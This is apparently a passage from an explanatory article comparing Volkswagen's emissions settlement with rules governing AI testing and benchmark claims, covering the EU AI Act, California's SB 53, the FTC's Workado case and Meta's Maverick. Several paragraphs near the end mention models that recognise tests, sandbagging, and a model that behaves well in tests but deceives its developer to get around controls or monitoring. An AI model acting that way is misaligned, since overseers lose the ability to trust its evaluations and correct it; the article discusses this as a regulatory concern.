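Volkswagen's US settlement over its 2.0-litre cars came to about $30,000 per car, most of it for owners. Regulators had made the owners' position much stronger by obtaining Volkswagen's admission and rejecting its repair plan.

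American regulators had several powers that the others lacked. They could stop Volkswagen from selling new models, and the law allowed a penalty for each car whether or not its owner had lost money. They could demand explanations, and lying to them was itself a crime. The pollution also harmed people who had never bought a Volkswagen, which gave the government a stronger reason to act than a misleading speed test would.

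Certification alone was not enough. European authorities also approved cars before sale but had no comparable power to seek penalties, and the large German fines came later. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission can fine companies but doesn't certify phones, and it set Samsung's penalty at 0.5% of the relevant sales.

### The rules for AI in late 2026

No general American or European law requires developers to obtain a certificate before releasing a language model, but several rules affect how they test models and what they say about the results.

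| Rule | What it requires about the tested version | Main sanction | Enforcement on this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's policy | Arena publishes scores only for publicly available models | Correction or removal of a score | LMArena ranked the released Maverick separately |
| US consumer law | Claims about performance must not mislead | Usually an order to stop, for a first offence | No known case about a special test version |
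| EU AI Act | Developers must evaluate the most powerful models and document the results | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty |

Consumer law comes closest to addressing misleading scores. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing had found 53% on general text. The FTC's order required Workado to have evidence for future claims but did not require any payment.

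A similar case against Meta over Maverick would be harder, because Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental version and the released model was free to download. The FTC could still argue that the wording misled readers, but customers would struggle to show that they had lost money.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document their testing since August 2025, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them with standardised methods. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. It can also demand access to a model, test it and, if necessary, order its withdrawal from the market.

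These powers resemble the EPA's, but the Commission can use them only after a developer has released a model. The Act also doesn't expressly require an advertised benchmark score to come from the released version. The Act would be of little immediate help with Maverick, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice for the Act goes further on models that recognise tests, and calls for developers to design evaluations that reduce the risk of sandbagging.

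SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it would not cover a chatbot's popularity score. Large developers must summarise their assessments of these risks when they release a frontier model, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about them. A developer that tested a safer version and presented the result as that of the released model could well break the law.

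The law also treats tests and ordinary use differently. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The requirement would cover a model that behaves well in such tests but deceives its developer in ordinary use, although the developer can report the deception only if someone detects it.

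For a hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, 1,200 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Imposing even the larger fine depends on whether a regulator can establish which model it is dealing with. After reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and American attorneys general demanded changes. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI released to fix the problem.
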